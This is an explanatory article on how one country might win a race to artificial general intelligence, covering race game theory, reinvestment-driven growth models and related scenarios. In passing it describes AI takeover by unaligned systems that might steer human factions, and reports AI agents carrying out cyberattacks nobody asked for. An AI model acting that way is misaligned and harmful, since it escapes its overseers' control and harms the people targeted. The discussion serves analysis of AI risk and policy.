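# A race to artificial general intelligence that one country wins: how reinvestment, shared gains and military balance decide the outcome

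## What is the scenario, and where did it come from?

In this scenario, several countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. One country gets ahead and reinvests most of what it earns from AI in chips, power plants, factories and research instead of consuming or sharing it, so it grows faster than its rivals. After some years the others cannot catch up, alone or in coalition, and can no longer refuse the leading country anything it seriously wants.

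For most of this scenario, the leading country does not need to use force or even intend to dominate anyone. Economists and security analysts have studied the scenario partly for that reason, and war-gamers and novelists have told their own versions of it. It could fail at several points. For instance, rivals might copy the technology as fast as the leader develops it, or attack while they still can.

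In late 2026 the serious contenders are the United States and China. After a September summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump still intended to outpace China, and neither government agreed to slow down (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Analysts disagree on whether China is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers have other goals for AI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026), while the economist Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe (quoted in Thompson, *How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). Both could be right, since Chan is talking about the government and Chorzempa about companies.

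### The terms

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cites two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while a paper by the economists Korinek and Suh defines it as AI that can perform every task humans can. If AI can do every task, the supply of workers no longer limits what an economy can produce, but if it can do only most of them, the remaining tasks may hold back the rest. Sytsma builds his main model on the stricter definition, then relaxes it and finds that lasting dominance is still possible.

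Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI. A country can pursue AGI without expecting either. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

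The leader is the country or bloc ahead in AI at a given time, and a follower is any country or bloc behind it. A first-mover advantage is a temporary lead in AI capability, use or hardware. The lead may grow, or it may fade through diffusion, which is the spread of technology from leader to followers by trade, copying, publication or theft. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world, though the holder may choose not to use it.

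A holder who did use it might create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself.

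The American atomic bomb illustrates how these terms fit together. In 1945 the United States had a clear first-mover advantage. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, were a channel for diffusion, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. No singleton followed, but it is debatable whether the United States held a decisive strategic advantage during those four years. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one reader thought that a sustained atomic attack in the first year could have won the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

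### How the idea developed

An early version of the scenario appears briefly in Bostrom's note on singletons, which he wrote up from remarks made in 2002 and published in a philosophy journal in 2006. He lists preventing extreme inequality among the reasons for wanting a good singleton. His example is a single state, group or person that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton itself. Bostrom argues that in a world of many states, a badly run one falls behind, its people leave, its neighbours invade or set an example, and better technology arrives from abroad, but that none of this can correct a bad singleton. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

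*Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014, focused on AI projects instead of states. In Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its capability gets far enough ahead of everyone else's. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. If that takes weeks, a lead of a few months may be enough for a decisive advantage. Governments appear mainly as bodies that might monitor a promising project or take it over.

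The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a note that Grace printed with her summary, that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This objection is strong against a small project but much weaker against a large country. A country that starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would match all the others combined after a threefold gain if their output stayed the same, though in practice it would grow.

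Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump, but Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) tried to make the case without one in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fictional scenario AI 2027, granted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the industrial era. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have beaten every country of that year combined about nine times in ten. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would shrink to between about four months and three years, which is an ordinary lead for a technology project. The leading project could use everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. He put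 the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart illustrate the difference. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind blowing on both cars, as when 90 percent of a project's new ideas come from public research, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a period would be nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

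The correction hurts small actors most, because a lead lasts only if the leader produces a large share of the world's progress and keeps it to itself, which a major country is more likely to manage than most companies. Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in the same review, was willing to accept that a major power might pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but he did not extend this to corporations.

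By 2025 the argument had turned to economics. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. It tentatively concluded that the United States or China probably could, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad. It left open whether any country would make that effort. In February 2026, Sytsma's study followed with a formal model of two competing blocs. It used the name "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. In his model, an intelligence explosion can produce such a lead, but so can wide use of AI with steady reinvestment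 of the proceeds, which makes the country that reinvests its gains central to the scenario.

Meanwhile, Bostrom's phrase had reached government. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that it was circulating among national-security specialists on AI. He said Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, believed that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan had doubts about this, and said that people who work on nuclear security find the idea very hard to accept.

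### Neighbouring scenarios

This scenario is easily confused with others in which a company takes over, an AI takes over, or the world agrees to a common government. All four share much of the same reasoning, and some cases fit more than one of them.

A company would have the furthest to grow. Forethought's 2025 essay describes how a firm might first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, then use it to acquire more than half the world's physical capital before competitors catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of that capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and machines and had nine months would need to double its holdings every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The essay calls doubling that fast unlikely immediately after AGI, although a later addition calls it more plausible after an intelligence explosion confined to software.

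The company would also have to overcome its own government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) rates a private firm as the least likely of AGI's possible builders to end up governing the world, because the state it operates under starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take control of it. If the state did take control, the company's lead would become the country's, and the country scenario might well begin this way. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation instead capturing the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, which foreigners might at first mistake for an American victory.

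In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in charge and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much of the older literature is about this scenario. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that he did not expect a human group to take over the world; he feared an unaligned AI inside the leading project. Sytsma leaves loss of control out of his model and assumes that a country can reliably deploy the AI it builds. The scenario in which one country wins needs the same assumption, so any estimate of its likelihood has to include the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. Outsiders might struggle to tell an AI takeover from a country's victory while it was happening. In a comment on Grace's page, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

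A world government formed by consent could also leave one agency at the top, but the other countries would have agreed to it while they could still refuse. Bostrom thought that a singleton created in advance might share the benefits more equitably than one that grew out of a single winner's lead. *AGI and World Government* explores an intermediate option, in which a coalition of democracies builds AGI together under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares and gives countries outside it major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The members would have consented to this arrangement, but to a country outside, the coalition might look much like a single country that had won the race. How much the difference mattered would depend on whether the assurances held.

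### What would count as winning

Three measures show how far the scenario has gone: how concentrated power is, how widely the gains from AI are shared, and the military balance. These can change independently. A singleton run by elected representatives of the whole world would concentrate power completely but could still spread the gains widely. A trailing country might fall far behind in income but keep enough nuclear weapons to refuse an ultimatum. Forethought's 2025 essay describes American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories, with the new robots built in Germany. In that case, the United States could have a large lead in AI while much of the wealth remained abroad.

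The main versions of the idea also measure different things. Bostrom defines a singleton by who makes the final decisions. Kokotajlo compared states by their ability to make war, using ratings borrowed from chess. Forethought measured shares of world output and deliberately excluded military intervention. Sytsma tracks the income gap between two blocs and separates the capacity to dominate from any intention to do so. A country could be far ahead on one of these measures while its rivals remain strong enough on another to refuse its demands.

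## Why would countries race if racing endangers all of them?

A country can build AGI sooner by testing less, but this raises the risk of a disaster that would spread beyond its borders. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and each unit of safety takes away one unit of skill. The team with the most skill left wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

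Suppose two teams have full enmity, and both know that one leads by 0.2 on a scale where complete safety would set a team back by 1. If the leader chooses a safety level above 0.2, its rival can overtake it by choosing a lower one, and would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader therefore chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. At half that enmity, the rival places some value on a safe defeat, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60 percent.

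Extra teams can also raise the risk, since the nearest rival is then likely to be closer. Surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who check whether a rival is racing may also find out how close it is.

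### Two countries, one choice

The teams in that model are already racing and decide only how careful to be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when a country would choose to speed up. Two countries each pick a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating means giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI later. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents risks such as misuse, a system that escapes control, or war between great powers.

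Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. The table gives the expected payoffs for two values of c.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 15 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 65 for the faster, 25 for the slower | 55 for the faster, 15 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 35 each |

When the cost c is 15, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. It gets 65 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 45 instead of 25 if the other accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and get 45 when both could have had 60 by holding back. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25, and winning is worth 80 points more than losing, so the gain is 20 points, which exceeds the cost of 15. The dilemma holds whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

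When the cost is 25, a country that accelerates alone gets 55 instead of 60, so mutual restraint becomes a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because a country that holds back alone gets 15 instead of 35. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will do the same. At a cost of 40, that threshold falls to 50 percent. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification, ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

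In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however great the danger. One reckless country is enough to expose both to the full danger, so a country that goes slowly alone gives up its chance of the prize without becoming any safer. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, going slowly might be the better choice even against a rival that was racing.

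Governments can also revise their choices during the race. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as nobody knows which round will be the last. A race to AGI ends when someone succeeds, so in RAND's second model each round has a fixed chance of producing AGI, and until then both countries earn returns from their progress.

Suppose those returns are the same at either pace, the shared loss is 15 points again, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round. The countries agree to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gains an advantage worth 20 points only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, so its expected gain is 2 points, far less than the 15 it loses by setting off the race. Cooperation can therefore last, even though the same numbers made it impossible in a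 single round. It breaks down only if AGI has more than a 75 percent chance of arriving before the other country can respond.

That chance grows if a country can hide its acceleration for years. It also grows as AGI gets nearer, although RAND's model holds it constant. An agreement would be easiest to keep while AGI seemed distant, but governments would then have the least reason to sign one.

Abraham and colleagues' model probably understates the temptation to accelerate for a country that reinvests its gains. If acceleration earns extra income, that country can spend it on more chips and power plants, which improve its odds in every later round, but the model keeps those odds fixed.

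### Why a leader and a follower reason differently

RAND's two countries are identical, but in a real race one is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in its model of the race to superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses to make its system safe. The winner's system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if it paused. Pausing slows a country down, but it can still win.

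What each country should do depends on four variables. The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a harm of 3 means that the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues describe the fourth variable, technological uncertainty, as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but one side always wins in their formulas, so it measures how far luck decides the race.

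The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). Each figure is the smallest loss from a catastrophe that makes pausing worthwhile. The leader is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries go at the same pace.

| | Either country, if level | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | any cost | 3.6 |
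| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A leader gains little by racing against a follower that has paused. Its chance of winning rises from 88 to 97 percent, which is hardly worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A follower gains more by racing while the leader pauses, because its chance rises from 12 to 38 percent. So if the catastrophe is two or three times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Both pause if the catastrophe is more than 3.6 times as bad, and both race if it is less than 1.4 times as bad.

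Evenly matched countries have a harder problem, because between 1.6 and 8.9 a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as in RAND's example with the higher cost. The figure has to be above 8.9 for each country to pause regardless of what the other does.

In RAND's model a country never gains by pausing alone, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. Their model fits better if the danger is a system escaping control, since whoever builds the system creates that risk. RAND's fits better if the danger is a war, which could grow out of the race itself. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops once someone wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, with its own chance of disaster.

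The thresholds are sensitive to the other variables. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the point at which evenly matched countries would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers it only to 5.9. Reducing the risk that racing carries from 15 percent to 5 percent raises the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 2.9.

Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will probably find all these thresholds low. But governments act on their own estimates, and some officials see defeat as the catastrophe. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*. Taken literally, this puts the cost in the model close to zero, because a catastrophe would be hardly worse than defeat. A government that held this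 view would race against any rival close to its own level.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the harm from racing as greater. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Most of this evidence predates Donald Trump's second term. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 and that Trump rejected it. Concern has spread among the people who build AI, but the model depends on what the two governments believe.

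### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI down and also keep the United States in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

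His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that democracies can safely slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead and would then run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If the projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves the same way at full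 enmity, using its whole lead for safety and no more.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete halt was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also admitted that a company in front speeds up the whole field. A leading country probably does the same, because its lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

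Amodei's argument depends on care greatly reducing the risk. If it does, a careful leader protects everyone, and a lead over rivals gives it time to be careful. If nobody knows how to control AGI, it matters much less who builds it first. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. The charge is only partly fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would face the same risks. But the military threat he describes does require China to keep control of its AI.

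Bauschard also asks what a country would be leading in. One country might have the best AI model while its rival has more robots, factories and power stations. A lead matters only if it lets a country do something to its rival that the rival cannot prevent. A small advantage on a test of AI models may not last until the next release.

How much safety work a leader can do without losing its lead depends on how large the lead is and how much the work slows it down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can slow its research and stay ahead, because its main advantage is in compute, the chips that train and run AI, and it has about nine times as much as China. Its lead in research is only a few months, and spies could erase most of it overnight. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart,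 which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A slower pace could also save time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion about regulation, estimating that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent.

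If these estimates are right, the prisoner's dilemma may disappear. In the RAND example, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of being first. If holding back reduced that chance only to 40 percent, a country would gain just 8 points by accelerating alone, well below the shared loss of 15, and mutual restraint would be stable.

Parrack's argument still supports keeping a lead, because it depends on the United States continuing to have far more compute than China. Anthropic, in two scenarios for 2028, likewise urges democracies not to squander their advantage in compute. China would see that advantage as the reason it could not risk slowing down, and in the Roussel model it takes much more fear of catastrophe to make a follower pause than to make a leader pause.

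### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race but argue that they are reasons not to race. A country races because it expects superintelligence to give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and because it expects rivals to know this. Rivals who know this have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power at home to overwhelm democratic checks.

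A country would have to avoid all three dangers to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Countries would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if they believed others were racing. This is the RAND game with the cost at 25, where the remaining problem is convincing each side that the other is holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions that supporters of a race usually make:

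- Building AGI soon is technically possible.
- AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, as long as competitors did not have it.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing or is likely to.

They first grant all four and argue that racing would still add too many separate dangers. These include a takeover by AI, misuse by the people who control it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. The dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. They then question whether AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, and whether other countries are racing.

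Supporters of racing also argue that researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by studying it, so a slowdown would delay the solution along with the danger. Amodei agrees that this was true in the past, and compares studying the safety of 2023 models to studying human psychology using bacteria. But he thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so extra time is now worth having.

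Whether China is racing may be the most important disputed fact. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They also quote Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right about China, an American sprint might provoke it into racing, but if they are wrong, an American pause could leave the United States exposed. The RAND example shows how much confidence a pause might require. That much confidence would be hard to justify without inspections, especially since Chinese companies may have different aims from their government.

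Rendall and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that a race would lead to preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. Dismissing superintelligence would also weaken the case for racing, since a government that does so has no motive to race for it. The danger of an attack does not weaken that case, because a government could believe in superintelligence and still not dare to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore has a weaker argument about war than about loss of control, where the danger does not depend on what the rival decides.

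Katzke and Futerman's argument is also narrower than their conclusion suggests, because it depends on a sudden jump in military capability. They think that if progress were gradual, other states would probably keep up and nobody would need to race. But a country that outgrew its rivals by reinvesting its gains might reach a decisive position gradually. Its rivals would have no obvious moment to attack, and its AI might never be powerful enough to alarm its own government. In that case, racing might not be self-defeating.

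Gradual growth would also make restraint harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which arms control has worked before. But Amodei describes AI helping to build better AI inside the companies that sell it to the public, so inspectors would have to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work.

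Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a definite goal, and that countries do not race for GDP in this sense. Competition over AI might not have a definite goal either. A government that wanted its economy to grow faster than its rivals' could reject every argument for racing to superintelligence and still end up far ahead.

### What the winner does next

The essayist Gwern Branwen has asked what a country would do after winning the race, a question both sides need to answer. The A in RAND's model combines all the expected benefits of being first, so its value depends on a guess about how the winner will behave.

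If the winner does nothing to stop its rivals, they may build AGI soon afterwards, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Being first would then give the winner only some extra time. It could use that time to make its own systems safe, but it would still face any risks from the systems its rivals built later. If it kept racing to stay ahead, it would never get the chance to slow down.

A lasting victory probably requires the winner to prevent others from building the same technology, by force, threats or agreement. In an earlier essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia and China are unlikely to associate that year with security. The more openly a leading country describes such an outcome, the more its rivals stand to lose by coming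 second, and the harder we should expect them to race.

A leader that intends to negotiate after winning could try to negotiate beforehand. Supporters of a lead can reply that a country gets better terms from a position of strength, and that a rival may take talks seriously only once it is losing. But a promise about what the winner will do can also change how countries behave during the race. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 15, suppose both countries promise to give the loser 15 of the winner's 100 points. The winner then gets 85, and the loser gets 35 instead of 20. Accelerating alone is now worth only 12.5 points, less than it costs, so mutual restraint becomes stable. For this to work, each country would have to believe the promise before choosing its pace, even though the winner might later be strong enough to break it.

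## How could a country that reinvests its gains outgrow all the others?

In the models of a race, victory is a single event, the day somebody builds AGI. A country could also pull ahead a little each year by investing more of its income in growth than its rivals do.

### A toy example

Suppose Country A produces 25 units of output a year and the rest of the world produces 75. Each unit invested, in any country, adds half a unit to yearly output from then on. A reinvests 60 percent of its output, so it grows by 30 percent a year (0.6 × 0.5). The others reinvest 20 percent and grow by 10 percent. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

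| Year | A's output | Everyone else's output | A's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 121 | 43% |
| 10 | 345 | 195 | 64% |
| 20 | 4,751 | 505 | 90% |

Country A's share of world output passes half after about 6.6 years and 90 percent after about 20. Country A takes nothing from the other countries, whose output rises almost sevenfold in the same 20 years.

A's own citizens are worse off at first. They consume 10 units in the first year, instead of the 20 they could consume if A reinvested only 20 percent like the other countries. For about four years they consume less than they otherwise would have, and they need about seven to make up everything they gave up. An elected government would probably face at least one election before its citizens were better off.

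So far A has kept its whole advantage. Suppose it instead fades with a half-life of five years, because rivals copy A's methods and hire its engineers. The advantage here is how much the ratio of A's output to everyone else's has grown since the start, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts the same. A's faster growth adds a fixed amount to the advantage each year, but the amount that fades increases with the advantage, so the two eventually balance and A levels off near 53 percent of world output. It now takes A more than 17 years to pass half. A would level off near 79 percent with a ten-year half-life and near 41 percent with a three-year one, so the speed of copying can decide whether A ever gets a majority.

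The others could also respond by reinvesting more. If they raised their rate to 60 percent in year five of the original example, A's share would stay at 43 percent from then on.

The example doesn't show how likely any of this is, because A's faster growth is an assumption. More elaborate models can have the same weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates five countries. Its rules let a country grow by 20 percent a month once its returns pass a threshold, while countries far behind grow by 10 percent, so the leaders pull away. The United States "dominates" in all ten runs, China in nine and Germany in seven, so the term doesn't mean that one country outgrows all the others.

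### How much could an investment yield?

A's growth rate is its reinvestment rate multiplied by the yield on each unit invested, and the example assumes that the yield never falls. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is the stock of capital, K, multiplied by a constant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces several well-known forecasts of explosive growth to this assumption. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same. In a standard model where capital earns 30 percent of income, doubling the capital raises output by only 23 percent. AGI could remove this limit because chips and robots are capital that does the work of people, so a country could invest in more workers as well as more machines.

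*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how high the yield might go. It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and assumes that AI and robots do all the work while no other technology improves. Growth then depends on how fast factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves. After allowing for the cost of robots and chips, poorer mines, more expensive energy and construction delays, the paper estimates that an economy that reinvested everything and ran its plants day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, would double in about 1.2 years. That is about 0.6 units of extra yearly output for each unit invested, slightly more than in the toy example. Today the world produces only about a quarter of a unit of yearly output per unit of physical capital, and much of that comes from human labour.

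At returns like these, how much a country saves matters a great deal. The same analysis compares two otherwise equal countries, one that saves everything and one that saves half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

But no existing economy is ready to grow that fast. To grow as fast as possible, the US would have to raise construction from 5 percent of output to about 20, and machinery from 1 percent to 17. The shift would take several years. A country with more heavy industry, such as China, would have less to change, so the leader in AI might not be the country that could reinvest most effectively.

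### When growth itself speeds up

Country A wins because it saves more. Tom Davidson argues in a 2025 essay for Forethought that a country could win without saving more, just by starting out bigger.

Rich economies have usually grown exponentially, doubling roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. After AGI, though, a country could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth might then become superexponential, which means that the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

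Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries with starting outputs of 25 and 20, and k set to 0.001.

| Year | Larger country's output (growth rate) | Smaller country's output (growth rate) | Ratio |
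|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (2.5%) | 20 (2%) | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 (5%) | 33 (3.3%) | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 2 |
| 36 | 250 (25%) | 71 (7%) | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 (100%) | 91 (9%) | 11 |

The gap between the countries seems to grow little for the first 30 years, and most of it opens in the last four. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 40, so it can describe only the period before some physical limit constrains growth.

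The smaller country reaches 50 in year 30 and 100 in year 40, always exactly ten years behind the larger one, like the second of the two cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A ten-year lead is modest when output doubles every 30 years, but if output doubles every two years, the leader produces 32 times as much, because ten years allows five doublings. This is why Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce nearly everything. He thinks technology might eventually let output double within weeks.

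This kind of lead is also temporary. The larger country stops growing once it reaches the limits of technology, and the smaller one reaches the same point ten years later, unless the larger country has used those ten years to prevent it.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

The formula treats each country as if it did not trade, but countries that trade with one another grow together. Davidson accepts that this changes the argument. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading while the other countries continued to trade with one another, they would form a bloc with 75 percent of output and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to refuse trade with the rest and still outgrow them. Being able to do so would give it a strong position in any trade negotiation.

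Davidson illustrates how one country could come to produce more than half of world output by using Britain's share, which rose eightfold with the Industrial Revolution. He applies the same factor to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, now about 1 to 3. That ratio would become 8 to 3, giving the United States just over 70 percent of world output. China, starting from about 1 to 4, would reach two thirds.

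This comparison shows that a new technology can greatly change a country's share of world output, but it is weak evidence that one country could produce more than half. Britain's share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. That rise took four centuries and never brought Britain near half, and a tiny share is much easier to multiply by eight than a large one.

A bloc would be closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. The bloc would lose this narrow majority if Australia, which produces 1.5 percent, left.

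Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for some goods. Making advanced chips, for instance, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that lost access to them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before trade ended would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover the loss in less than two years. He thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more likely, in which the leader's growth slows but its output never falls.

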